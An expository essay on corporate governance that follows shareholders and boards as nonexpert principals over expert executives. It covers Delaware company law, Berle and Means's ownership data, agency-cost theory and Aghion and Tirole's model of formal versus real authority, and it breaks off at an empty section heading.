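# Corporate boards and shareholders as nonexpert principals over expert management

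## Who decides what in a public company?

A public company is a business whose shares anyone can buy and sell on a stock exchange. A share is a claim on what remains after the company has paid everyone with a fixed claim, such as workers, suppliers and lenders, so economists call shareholders the residual claimants. Most shares also carry a vote. A large company may have hundreds of thousands of shareholders, nearly all of whom own a tiny fraction of it and know little about the business, a pattern called dispersed ownership. Full-time executives, led by a chief executive, run the company from day to day. The shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the executives. Most directors of a large company work part-time and have careers elsewhere.

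Economists treat decision-making in a public company as a chain of delegation. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who usually knows more about it. Shareholders are principals to the directors, and directors are principals to the executives. At each link, the agent may want something different from the principal. The principal's resulting losses, including the cost of monitoring the agent, are called agency costs. Shareholders and directors hold formal authority, meaning the recognised right to decide. There is an old dispute over whether they use it to steer the company, changing what executives do, or mostly to ratify, approving or rejecting what executives have prepared. Statute determines which rights they hold, and these are fairly easy to establish.

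### The division of powers in Delaware

An American company chooses which state's company law governs it, and Delaware is the usual choice. According to Open Casebook's teaching text *The Delaware General Corporation Law*, Delaware law governs two-thirds of US public companies and more than 60% of the Fortune 500, the country's largest companies by revenue.

The central rule, section 141 in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, requires the board to manage the company's business or direct others who manage it. Directors can therefore appoint executives to run the company and keep the larger decisions for themselves. *The Delaware Way*, a guide from the State of Delaware, lists some of these decisions, including long-term plans, strategy, and the hiring and firing of executive officers. Section 141 does not require directors to understand the business. A director must be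 a natural person, and the company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) or bylaws (its internal rules) may set other qualifications.

Boards do much of their work in committees, usually with separate ones for audit, executive pay and board nominations. Committee members are often independent directors, who are not executives and have no material tie to the company. In companies formed since July 1996, a committee may exercise almost all of the board's powers, though it cannot change the bylaws or approve a merger on the board's behalf. The law also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Its drafters evidently expected directors to get much of their information from the officers they oversee.

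Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, shareholders elect the directors at an annual meeting, and each share carries one vote unless the charter says otherwise. Few shareholders attend. Most who vote do so by proxy, which means they authorise someone else, usually people management has picked, to cast their votes at the meeting. By default, the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed nominee can be elected with a single vote. Shareholders can adopt a bylaw that sets a stricter test, and the board cannot then repeal it.

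Holders of a majority of the shares can also remove a director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. A company can limit this power by dividing its directors into three classes, with one class elected each year. Shareholders can then remove directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise, and they need two annual elections to replace a majority of the board. They can call a special meeting between those elections only if the charter or bylaws give them that right.

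A short list of other decisions needs the shareholders' consent, and on nearly all of them the board moves first:

- **Mergers.** Under the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* subchapter, directors approve the agreement and declare it advisable, and holders of a majority of the outstanding shares then adopt or reject it. The shareholders of a company that survives the merger get no vote if its charter and existing shares stay as they were and it issues new shares equal to no more than 20% of the old ones. A large company can therefore often buy a smaller one without asking its own shareholders.
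- **Charter changes.** The order is the same under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, with exceptions for minor matters such as a new company name.
- **Selling substantially all the assets, or dissolving the company.** Both need a majority of the outstanding shares under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter. Shareholders can dissolve a company without the directors, but only if every one of them consents in writing, which in a public company will not happen.

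Neither the board nor the shareholders can change the charter without the other's consent, as Open Casebook points out, but only the board can propose a change. The board can also drop an asset sale after shareholders have approved it, and it can reserve the same right over mergers and charter changes. On these matters, the shareholders' statutory role is limited to ratification, meaning that they accept or reject a text someone else wrote. Their veto can still influence plans if executives abandon those they expect shareholders to reject, but this influence would not be visible in the vote count alone.

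### The business judgment rule

Shareholders who think the directors have made a bad decision will seldom get help from a court. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of loyalty, which bars them from putting their own interests first, and a duty of care, which obliges them to inform themselves before they decide. The business judgment rule is a presumption in the directors' favour. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest in a decision, and the board made it in good faith and with due care, a court will not second-guess it, even if it later proves unwise. The State of Delaware describes the rule as the centrepiece of its company law.

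Due care is itself a lenient test. Judges ask how long the directors had to study the material, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took outside advice. They intervene only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful person in that position would do. A company's charter may also exempt directors from damages for a breach of care, but not for disloyalty. The State of Delaware reasons that sensible shareholders want directors to take good-faith risks, and that directors who feared a lawsuit after every failure would take too few. Directors are supposed to examine critically what management gives them, but because liability is so hard to establish, whether they do so depends mostly on the directors themselves.

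When most of the board has a personal stake in a transaction, the presumption may no longer apply, and the directors may have to show that the terms were fair. However, the current section 144 of the Delaware Code protects the transaction from challenge because of this conflict if informed directors without a stake approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, or if a majority of the votes cast by informed shareholders without a stake are in favour.

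All this rests on the principle that directors manage the company, even though the money at risk belongs to the shareholders. Delaware's Supreme Court stated it in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), and lawyers still treat it as fundamental, as in the practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023).

### Berle and Means

Distrust of this arrangement predates Delaware's statute. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Marks, 1998) quotes Adam Smith's complaint in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that directors who manage "other people's money" will not watch over it as partners watch over their own. Smith expected "negligence and profusion" to follow, and thought this was why joint-stock companies in foreign trade had seldom competed successfully with private merchants.

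The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means quantified the complaint in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which started the modern debate. Its first chapter, excerpted in *From The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (2009), contrasts the typical nineteenth-century firm, owned and run by an individual or a small group, with companies that combined the property of tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

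The measurements came from Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. Means defined control as the actual power to select the board, or most of it, whether by holding the votes or by pressuring those who do. He took the 200 largest US railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929, which together held nearly half of all corporate assets outside finance, and sorted them by type of control.

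| Who had control | Where Means drew the line | Share of companies | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | No shareholder big enough to dominate; no known dominant stake above 5% | 44% | 58% |
| Users of a legal device | Control without matching ownership, for example through chains of holding companies or non-voting shares | 21% | 22% |
| A minority shareholder | A dominant stake of roughly 20% or more, but no majority | 23% | 14% |
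| A majority owner | Between 50% and 80% | 5% | 2% |
| A near-sole owner | About 80% or more | 6% | 4% |
| A receiver | Company in receivership | 1% | Negligible |

The Pennsylvania Railroad was the extreme case of dispersed ownership. Its largest shareholder, a savings association for the railroad's employees, held 0.34% of the stock. The twenty largest shareholders together held 2.7%, and no director or officer held as much as 0.1%.

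Means found that when no shareholder owned enough to choose the board, the proxy system in effect let management choose it. A small shareholder could stay away, attend and cast a handful of votes, or sign a proxy in favour of a committee that management had appointed. Attending was pointless, and the other two options left the choice to the managers, who could "virtually dictate their own successors" while the shareholder acted as a "rubber stamp".

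Small shareholders have good reason to put up with this, as Marks shows with an example. In it, a shareholder owns 0.01% of a company, and better managers would add $10 million to the company's value, so the shareholder would gain $1,000. A campaign to collect proxies costs $100,000, which the company refunds only if the challenger wins. The chance of winning might be one in ten, because other shareholders do not study the rival arguments when their single votes will almost certainly not matter. The expected gain is then $100 and the expected cost is $90,000, so shareholders stay passive, which economists call rational apathy.

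Shareholders did sometimes revolt against management. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign over some dubious transactions. Stewart refused, and denied Rockefeller the use of the company's proxy machinery at the next election, in early 1929. Rockefeller wrote to the shareholders at his own considerable expense and hired eminent lawyers, while the board backed Stewart and the company declared a 50% stock dividend. Four days before the vote, both sides claimed a majority. Rockefeller won with 59% of all outstanding votes. Means took the case as the approximate border of management control, because a shareholder with less money or a less prominent name might well have lost.

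Berle and Means had two worries about what they had found. The first, close to Smith's, was that people who control a company can often gain more by profiting at its expense than by earning profits for it, even if they own a good deal of its stock. The second was about power. *Berle and Means revisited* (Mizruchi, 2004) summarises it as a warning about a class of professional managers whom neither shareholders nor the wider public could hold to account, with serious consequences for American democracy. Berle and Means wanted the claims of both owners and controllers to yield to those of the community, rather than simply to hand power back to the owners. In a passage that Marks quotes, they argued that shareholders, by giving up control and responsibility, had also given up the right to have the company run solely in their interest.

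The figures are less reliable than their fame suggests, as Means admitted. He had reasonably definite information on almost two-thirds of the companies. For the rest he relied on newspaper reports, inference and, in some cases, "street knowledge", and he called many of the classifications careful guesses. The railroad figures are the most reliable. When a congressional inquiry published its own data on railroad ownership, Means checked his earlier classifications against them and found almost no errors. The figures for industrial companies, which make up more than half of the list, are the least reliable.

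Two features of Means's method also raise the 44% figure. He counted a company as under management control if its dominant shareholder was another company with no dominant shareholder of its own, so the figure includes some firms in which one holder had a commanding stake. Where ownership was scattered, he largely inferred that management chose the board, which is plausible given how proxies worked, but he did not observe it company by company.

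Later historians have gone further and questioned whether ownership and control had separated as widely as the book claimed. Cheffins and Bank (2011), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, reviewed this literature and still kept the separation as a reference point for the study of US companies. That seems right, though the exact percentages deserve little weight. The pattern covers most of the assets in the sample and is clearest where the data are best, so it would hold even if many of the guesses were wrong.

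### Who owns the shares now

Ownership has since become concentrated again, this time in the hands of institutions that invest other people's savings. Investment companies, chiefly mutual funds and exchange-traded funds, held 33% of US corporate equities at the end of 2025, according to the *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* from ICI, the fund industry's trade association. The total institutional share is larger, because pension funds, insurers and hedge funds also hold shares.

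Much of the growth has gone to index funds, which buy every company in a market index instead of picking among them. The "Big Three" managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, dominate that business. Bebchuk and Hirst documented in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that these firms had almost quadrupled their combined stake in the large US companies of the S&P 500 index over two decades. They now own roughly 20% of the US stock market, according to Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*.

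Twenty percent is about where Means put the border between management control and control by a minority shareholder. The comparison is limited, because three separate firms hold the stake, and they hold it for savers who ordinarily do not cast the votes themselves, which adds a layer of delegation. For a holder with 7% of the company in Marks's example, the expected gain from a challenge at the same one-in-ten odds rises from $100 to $70,000, not far below the expected cost, and a holder with that many votes would start with better odds. But the gain would go mainly to the savers, and Semafor reports that the three managers have overwhelmingly backed the sitting directors in contested elections.

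## What does it cost owners to delegate to managers who know more?

Adam Smith, Berle and Means all thought that managers would look after other people's money badly. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave economists a way to add up the resulting agency costs by dividing them into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent, through audits, budget limits or pay schemes. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, including the profitable deals an executive misses because she accepted limits on what she may sign. Despite monitoring and bonding, the agent's decisions will still differ somewhat from those that would serve the principal best, and the residual loss is the dollar value of that difference.

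### Who pays for the perks

A manager who owns the whole company bears the full cost when she spends its money on her own comfort. If she owns 5%, she bears five cents of each dollar, and the other shareholders bear the rest. Suppose she could spend $1 million of company money on a private jet that does nothing for the business but is worth $100,000 to her. As sole owner, she would refuse. With a 5% stake, the jet costs her $50,000, so she buys it and gains $50,000, while the other shareholders lose $950,000. Together, she and the other shareholders are $900,000 worse off.

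Jensen and Meckling built their model around perks, but they thought the main problem was probably that a manager with a small stake would put less effort into finding profitable new ventures, or would avoid them because learning new technologies is too much trouble. This should worry nonexpert owners more than perks do, because an auditor can find a corporate jet in the accounts but not a venture that nobody proposed.

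Investors anticipate this incentive and pay less for the shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 million while its founder owns all of it, and everyone expects extra perks to reduce that to $90 million once she has sold 95%. Buyers will then pay 95% of $90 million, or $85.5 million. Her remaining 5% is worth $4.5 million, so she has $90 million in total. She bears the whole $10 million loss, and her only compensation is her enjoyment of the perks. The same is true for any fraction *a* she keeps, because if the company will be worth *V* after the sale, her wealth is (1 − *a*)*V* + *aV* = *V*.

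The founder therefore has a reason to let outsiders restrain her. If audits costing $1 million would limit her extra perks to $3 million, the company would be worth $96 million, and she would gain $6 million by agreeing to the audits before the sale. She will agree if she values the perks she gives up at less than that. Who pays the auditor does not matter, because the share price adjusts either way. Agency costs fall from $10 million to $4 million, and cutting them further would cost more than it saved. Jensen and Meckling concluded that some agency cost is unavoidable, and that calling it waste means comparing the company with an imaginary one in which it costs nothing to make managers obey.

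This result is less reassuring for a company whose founder sold out long ago, because someone other than the present chief executive sold the shares and bore the discount. Shareholders also bear the loss if managers turn out worse than the share price allowed for. Jensen and Meckling assumed that outside shares carry no votes, so their model cannot explain what shareholders' votes are for. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) discusses this gap.

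A chief executive's 5% stake in a company deters vanity projects better than it deters theft. Ma and Shleifer imagine an executive whose entire wealth is 5% of a $1 billion company, or $50 million. A vanity project that loses $100 million would cost this executive $5 million, a tenth of everything they own, and few people would pay that for the prestige of running a bigger company. But an executive who steals a dollar from the company gains a full dollar and loses only five cents on the stake, so no ordinary shareholding will deter theft. Ma and Shleifer argue that each kind of agency cost needs its own remedy: the law for self-dealing, incentive pay for perks, and debt for managers who want to expand too much, because interest payments take away the spare cash.

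### Paying for performance

Shareholders could try to avoid watching managers by paying them for results. But results depend partly on luck, and managers who dislike risk want extra pay for bearing it. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives a formula for a simple case in which the manager receives a fixed sum plus a share of the measured result. The best share is

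1 / (1 + *r* × *v* × *k*)

where *r* is how much the manager dislikes risk, *v* is the variance of the noise in the measure, and *k* is how steeply the personal cost of extra effort rises. If the three multiply to 1, the manager should get half of each additional dollar. If they multiply to 9, the manager should get a tenth. The harder it is to tell effort from luck, the weaker the incentive should be.

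Better measures help. Under the informativeness principle, which Holmström and Steven Shavell published separately in 1979, a measure is worth adding to the contract if and only if it reveals something about what the agent did that the existing measures do not. Holmström's example is burglary insurance. A break-in is evidence that the customer was careless about locks. If locks have no effect on how much a burglar takes once inside, the insurer learns nothing more about the customer's care from the size of the loss, so the customer should pay a fixed amount of any claim and the insurer should pay the rest.

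The principle suggests that boards should compare executives with their rivals, because rivals' profits help to show how much of a good year was luck. When the oil price rises, nearly every oil company does well, whoever runs it. Yet VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* reports that chief executives' bonuses often aren't adjusted for how their industry performed. It cites Bertrand and Mullainathan's view that many companies with scattered shareholders are poorly governed. Holmström accepts the criticism in many cases but would not remove the oil price from oil executives' pay entirely, because they should consider it when they invest. He is more confident about delaying rewards until late information arrives, and thinks it was clearly unsound for companies in the 1990s to let executives sell their stock options so quickly.

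Nonexperts can compare a company with its rivals without knowing much about the business. But managers have many tasks, and outsiders can measure only some of them. A strong reward for a measurable task draws effort away from the others. Wells Fargo, an American bank, rewarded its branch managers for selling customers more products and measured their performance daily. Some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties, and the chief executive eventually resigned. Holmström concludes that companies often do better with weak financial incentives, or none, and should rely more on rules and job design. But writing good rules takes knowledge of the work, which distant owners lack.

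### The market for managers

Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, thought that shareholders could leave most of the work of disciplining managers to others. Shareholders spread their money over many companies, so they have little reason to supervise any one of them. Managers cannot spread their careers this way. Their future pay depends on how well their present company does, and they watch each other because a bad colleague damages everyone's prospects. Fama called ownership of the firm "an irrelevant concept" because he saw a company as a set of contracts, with shareholders supplying one input, the willingness to bear risk. He suggested that competing top managers, rather than shareholders, might be the best people to control the board, with outside directors as referees who make it harder for the managers to collude.

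The argument works only if misconduct lowers a manager's future wages by as much as it costs the firm. Fama gives three conditions for this: employers must be unsure of a manager's talent and tastes, so that they learn something from performance; they must use that information sensibly; and the resulting changes in pay must be large enough. In his formal example, the wage equals the manager's expected output, and employers revise that expectation by a fixed fraction of the gap between actual and expected output. If the fraction is a half, a single $100,000 shortfall cuts the next year's wage by $50,000, the following year's by $25,000, and so on, until the cuts add up to the full $100,000.

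Repayment takes time, though, and it is slower when results are noisy because sensible employers react less to each one. If they revise by only a tenth, a manager five years from retirement repays about $41,000 of the $100,000, compared with about $97,000 if they revise by a half. Fama acknowledged that discipline weakens near the end of a career and can be too strong for people with long careers ahead of them. He also assumed an interest rate of zero, which makes late punishment count in full. The labour market therefore does least to restrain an older chief executive in a business whose results are hard to interpret, which is also where a nonexpert board most needs help.

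Fama's market also depends on employers competing for managers. According to *Motivation Under Monopsony* (2026), a paper about workers in general, standard models let wages respond equally to good and bad news about a worker, but this fails when competition for workers is weak. If workers have no outside offers, an employer can still cut the pay of someone who does badly but faces little pressure to give a raise to someone who does well.

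### Four steps of a decision

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divided a company's decisions into four steps. For a new factory, executives draw up the plan (initiation) and the board approves or rejects it (ratification). If the board approves, executives build the factory (implementation), and the board measures how well they did and rewards them accordingly (monitoring). Fama and Jensen called the executives' two steps decision management and the board's two steps decision control.

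The work is divided this way because some knowledge is hard to pass on. In a small business, one or two people may have nearly all of it, and the most efficient arrangement is for them to take all four steps and own the company, since they then bear the losses from their own mistakes. In a large company, many people each have a piece of the knowledge, and no single group of them could easily supply all the capital. It makes sense for those who know the details to propose and carry out decisions, but they are spending other people's money, so somebody else should approve their proposals and judge the results.

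Fama and Jensen claimed that organisations survive partly because they separate these roles. Competition favours whoever can deliver a product at the lowest price, and an organisation whose managers approve their own plans with outsiders' money will tend to waste it. They pointed out that large professional partnerships, mutual funds and insurers, and non-profits also have a top board or committee that can hire and fire managers and ratify their decisions. Even small non-profits have boards, where letting one person decide everything would otherwise be simpler.

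This evidence shows that the arrangement is common, which is some reason to think it useful, but Fama and Jensen did not compare survival rates with and without it. Their theory is also hard to test on the most interesting case, a board that seems to do whatever the chief executive wants. They acknowledged that such a company might lack real separation and suffer for it, but they expected that a dominant chief executive had more often learned to work well with the board's controls.

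Fama and Jensen wrote that most shareholders of large companies are not qualified to take part in decisions, and so delegate to a board of experts, which ratifies them. They found it natural for executives to be the board's most influential members and, when the system works well, to nominate the outside directors. This gives the people who initiate decisions a good deal of influence over ratification. Fama and Jensen relied on the outside directors' reputations to keep initiation and ratification separate. Most outside directors are senior managers elsewhere, and their own market value should fall if a board they sit on fails badly. The board can also learn from managers about each other, and a takeover remains possible if these controls fail.

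### Demsetz's objection

Demsetz (1983) argued in *The Structure of Ownership and the Theory of the Firm* that scattered ownership can raise a company's value, even though its managers take more perks. Investors choose how much of a company to hold. A large stake makes it worthwhile to watch the managers, but it ties up the investor's wealth in one business, and investors want a higher return for that risk. When a company needs a great deal of capital, spreading the risk among many shareholders can save more than the extra cost of poor monitoring.

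Demsetz also doubted that owners make better managers. An owner who runs the company can indulge personal tastes at work, and nobody can stop it. His example was the elder Henry Ford, who in later life insisted on dominating his subordinates while Ford Motor Company declined. Demsetz thought outside shareholders would probably not have tolerated this for so long. A shareholder who never visits the office gets no pleasure from the boss's indulgences there and cares only about profit.

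He also argued that ownership was less scattered than people supposed. Over 1973–82, directors and managers held on average 2.1% of the shares in the ten largest American manufacturers on the Fortune 500 list, but about 20% in ten companies from the middle of the list and ten from the bottom. Even at the largest ten, the twenty biggest shareholders together held an average of 18% in 1976. These samples are small, and a combined stake of 18% is useful only if its holders act together.

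The first part of the objection seems right under Jensen and Meckling's model too, since a founder in that model sells shares only when the benefits exceed the agency costs. This does not show that every company has found its best ownership structure, and the argument depends on the law. Ma and Shleifer report that scattered ownership turned out to be rare outside the United States. Where the law protects small investors poorly, insiders can take those investors' money, and large shareholders keep control.

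### Why give authority to people who know less?

None of these theories assumes that shareholders understand the business. The usual case for giving them the votes, which the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made in *Voting in Corporate Law* (1983), rests on shareholders' incentives. A lender gains nothing from further success once the company can repay the loan, so it would turn down many good risks. An employee on a fixed wage is in a similar position. Shareholders, as residual claimants, gain or lose from each additional dollar, so they have the best reason to want decisions that raise the company's total value. The argument is weaker when a company is deep in debt, because shareholders then gain from gambles whose losses would fall mainly on the lenders. It also doesn't solve the problem of small shareholders' rational apathy.

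Votes can be useful even to shareholders who never study the company, because they can sell their votes along with their shares. Ma and Shleifer describe how Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed this idea in the 1980s. Someone who could run the company better can buy enough shares to replace its management. If each share carries one vote, the buyer also has to pay for the claim on profits that comes with each vote, which discourages people who want control only to loot the company. In this account, shareholders receive dividends because they, or someone who buys their shares, could remove a board that withheld them.

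Hart and Luigi Zingales later questioned whether shareholders want only money. Suppose a company can add $1 million to its profits by polluting a river that would cost $5 million to clean. Shareholders who care about the river would rather the company did not pollute than take the $1 million and try to repair the damage. Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to serve shareholders' welfare, including their ethical concerns, and not just the market value of their shares. This gives nonexperts a stronger claim to authority, because executives may know the business better but have no special knowledge of what shareholders value. Ma and Shleifer are doubtful. They argue that shareholders with such goals would pay more for companies that pursued them, and it has proved hard to find goals for which shareholders deliberately accept a lower market value.

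Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout argued in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999) that directors do not work for shareholders alone. In their view, employees, lenders and others also make investments they cannot easily take elsewhere, such as years spent learning skills that only one company needs. Each group would hesitate to invest if another could later seize the gains, so all of them, including shareholders, hand control to a board that has authority over all of them and settles their disputes. This theory explains why the law gives directors so much freedom, but not why only shareholders normally elect them. Jensen objected that a manager with several goals is accountable for none of them.

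Stephen Bainbridge's *Director Primacy* (2003) also put the board at the centre, but kept shareholders' wealth as the board's goal. Thousands of shareholders with different information and interests cannot run a company by consensus, so somebody must be able to decide for all of them. Bainbridge accepted that directors will sometimes abuse this power and that shareholders need some way to hold them to account. But he warned that a power to review decisions easily becomes a power to make them. Shareholders who could overturn any decision they disliked would in effect be running the company, and they would know less about it than the directors they overruled.

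## When does the right to decide give real control?

People with the power to overrule a decision may not use it, though Bainbridge feared that shareholders who could overrule directors would end up running the company. A board that knows little about a proposal has reason to approve it, because any alternative it picked for itself could easily be worse. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) provides the standard model of this situation. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends on who has the information. Its first example is companies, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

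### The model

A principal, such as a board, hires an agent, such as a management team, to find a project. There are at least three candidate projects, which look identical at the start, and only one can go ahead. If none does, both parties get zero. Some candidates are bad enough that neither party would choose a project without knowing more about it.

The principal and the agent both investigate, and each learns either the payoffs of every project or nothing. The principal learns the payoffs with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. Raising these probabilities takes effort, *g*P(*E*) for the principal and *g*A(*e*) for the agent, and each further increase takes more effort than the last.

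The principal's favourite project earns her a profit of *B*. The agent's favourite gives him a private benefit of *b*, such as perks, better career prospects or an easier job. Congruence is the degree to which one party's favourite also benefits the other. The agent's favourite earns the principal *αB* on average, and the principal's favourite gives the agent *βb* on average, where *α* and *β* are above zero and at most one. In the simplest case, only two projects are worth considering, and *α* is the chance that both parties prefer the same one.

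If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, since *αB* is better than nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The principal's expected payoff is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*P(*E*)

and the agent's is

*Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*A(*e*).

Each party investigates until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in. When the principal becomes informed she gains *B*, but she gives up the *eαB* she could have expected from approving the agent's proposal. When the agent becomes informed he gains *b*, but only if the principal is not. Setting these gains equal to the marginal costs, written with a prime, gives two conditions:

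*B*(1 − *eα*) = *g*P′(*E*)

(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*A′(*e*)

The first condition implies that the principal investigates less when the agent works harder or when their interests are closer. The second implies that the agent works less hard when the principal investigates more, because what the agent learns is useless to him if the principal overrules him.

In this model, unlike in ordinary auditing, more checking can discourage the agent from looking for the right answer when nobody knows it beforehand. If both parties know beforehand what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement, more checking makes the agent behave better.

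### When ignorance hurts

A numerical example shows how much this matters. Let *B* and *b* both equal 1, let the agent's effort cost *e*²/2, and let the principal's cost *cE*²/2, so that a higher *c* means she finds the business harder to understand. Quadratic costs are a simplification, since Aghion and Tirole assumed that complete certainty would be prohibitively expensive. The two conditions become 1 − *eα* = *cE* and *e* = 1 − *E*, and together they give

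*E* = (1 − *α*) / (*c* − *α*).

| Congruence (*α*) | Principal's search cost (*c*) | Principal informed (*E*) | Agent informed (*e*) | Chance of no project | Principal's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

With congruence at 0.6, a principal whose search cost rises from 2 to 5 loses most of her real authority, and the agent gets his favourite project 83% of the time instead of 51%. Yet she is better off, because he works harder, they end up with no project less often, and his favourites serve her fairly well. With congruence at 0.2, he also works harder, but what he finds is worth too little to her to make up for the lost control. At 0.4, the benefit of his extra effort and her loss of control roughly cancel out. So how much a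 nonexpert principal's ignorance hurts her depends on how far the agent's interests are from hers, which she may not be in a good position to judge.

The principal could also give the agent the formal right to decide. In this example, the agent would then investigate until he was certain, the principal would stop investigating, and her payoff would equal *α*. At either search cost, she would do better by handing over the decision than by keeping it if *α* were 0.6, and worse if it were 0.2. Aghion and Tirole concluded more generally that principals should keep the decisions they know well from experience, and those where the agent's wishes would harm them most.

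Formal authority can still be of some use to an ignorant principal. Aghion and Tirole considered a case in which one of the serious options would lose her money. If the agent can prove which one, she can refuse to approve any project until he does. She doesn't need to know which project is best, but she must be able to check the proof.

Shareholders can often take control back from executives through a takeover or a contested board election, but both are expensive, so they make sense only when the executives' choice is bad enough to justify the expense. Aghion and Tirole called this arrangement contingent delegation. It gives executives more freedom than a rule of prior approval would, but less than an irrevocable right to decide.

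### Five ways to lose control

Aghion and Tirole listed several things that increase the agent's real authority while the principal keeps the formal right to decide.

Overload reduces a superior's real control. A superior with many subordinates has less time to investigate each one's proposals, as happened at the headquarters of the large conglomerates formed in the 1960s. In the model, the best size for an organisation always involves some overload. The last subordinate hired would lose the company money if everybody else behaved as before, but the hire convinces the others that the superior will be too busy to interfere, so they work harder. They would not believe a promise not to interfere from a superior with time to spare.

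Urgency has a similar effect, since a principal who must decide quickly can make only a cursory check. Aghion and Tirole observed that directors who get involved only once the papers arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. An agent with a self-serving proposal might hold it back until little time remains, although a late proposal could look suspicious.

Performance pay also shifts control to the agent, because it makes him more likely to come up with a proposal and gives the principal less reason to check. General Electric, an American conglomerate, seems to have worked this way in the 1980s. Its head office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and otherwise gave them little attention, but it was closely involved in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where performance was harder to measure.

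Dividing the profits among many principals usually weakens monitoring, for the same reason that small shareholders are rationally apathetic. In the numerical example, with congruence at 0.6 and a search cost of 2, replacing one owner with ten equal owners cuts the chance that at least one owner becomes informed from 29% to 19%. But if the cost of investigating rises very steeply with effort, many owners who each investigate a little can learn more than a single owner who investigates thoroughly.

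Finally, a principal may deliberately overrule the agent only on important matters, which can build her a reputation that preserves his initiative on the rest. Unlike a principal who rubber-stamps, she knows what she is letting through, but an outsider would find the two hard to tell apart. Counting vetoes in board minutes would not help because, as with shareholder votes, the count leaves out plans that executives dropped in advance.

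### Why executives keep quiet

An agent who already knows something useful can also choose whether to share it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, sharing makes it more likely that the principal will become informed and decide for herself. The agent gets *βb* on average if she does, and *b* with probability *e* if she stays ignorant, so he shares only if *β* is greater than *e*. In the numerical example, if *β* equals *α*, he keeps quiet in all four rows of the table.

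*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) applies this problem to directors, who both advise and monitor the chief executive. In the model, the chief executive knows which set of projects is relevant. The directors have outside expertise that helps to pick the best project in that set, but they cannot use it until they know which set it is. If he tells them, he gets better advice, but they also become more likely to take the decision away from him, and he values control for its own sake.

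His choice depends on how independent the board is, on a scale *I* from 0 to 1, where a more independent board finds it less costly to intervene. Let *V*₀ be his uncertainty about the best project without informed advice, *V* his uncertainty with it, and *b* the value he places on keeping control. He shares his information if

*V*₀ − *V* ≥ *I* × *V* × (*b* − *V*).

The left side is what he gains from better advice. On the right, *I* × *V* is the increase in the chance that the board takes over, and *b* − *V* is what he loses if it does, after allowing for the better project an informed board chooses. When *b* is large enough, he tells the board everything if its independence is below a cut-off and nothing if it is above.

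Suppose the chief executive's preferred project differs from the shareholders' by 0.05, when the best project could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A fully independent board would intervene about seven times as often if he kept it informed as it would if he told it nothing. If his cut-off for sharing information were 0.5, a board with that degree of independence would be fully informed and would intervene nearly four times as often as a fully independent board that was told nothing, so the more independent board would exercise less control.

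How friendly a board should be depends on how much the chief executive cares about control. If he cares little, he will talk even to a fully independent board, and shareholders should appoint one. If he cares more, they should make the board just friendly enough to keep him talking. If he cares a great deal, they may do better to appoint a fully independent board and accept that he will withhold information. But if he is very likely to be the only one with the information, shareholders should always choose a board he will talk to. Adams and Ferreira warned that making boards more independent will not improve oversight unless directors also get better access to information.

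Another solution is to separate advising from monitoring, as Germany does with its management and supervisory boards. In the model, the chief executive can then take advice from the management board without giving the supervisors information they could use against him. Critics complain that German supervisors hear too little from managers. Adams and Ferreira replied that the separation can be worthwhile despite this drawback when executives value control highly.

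*When Are Uninformed Boards Preferable?* (Isaka, 2016) extends the model to chief executives who differ in what they know. Badly informed chief executives need advice most, but may avoid consulting a board with outside knowledge because they fear it will reject the project. Shareholders can then do better with a board that knows only what insiders know, because such chief executives will at least consult it. This is most likely when bad appointments are common and inside information is valuable.

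In all these models, shareholders decide what kind of board they have. Adams and Ferreira acknowledged that shareholders may have little effective control over this in practice, though they thought activist investors and the threat of takeover might push companies towards the right structure. If management picks the directors, as Means thought it did in companies with scattered ownership, the board will probably be friendly to management, but there is no reason to expect the degree of friendliness to suit shareholders.

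### The case for a hostile board

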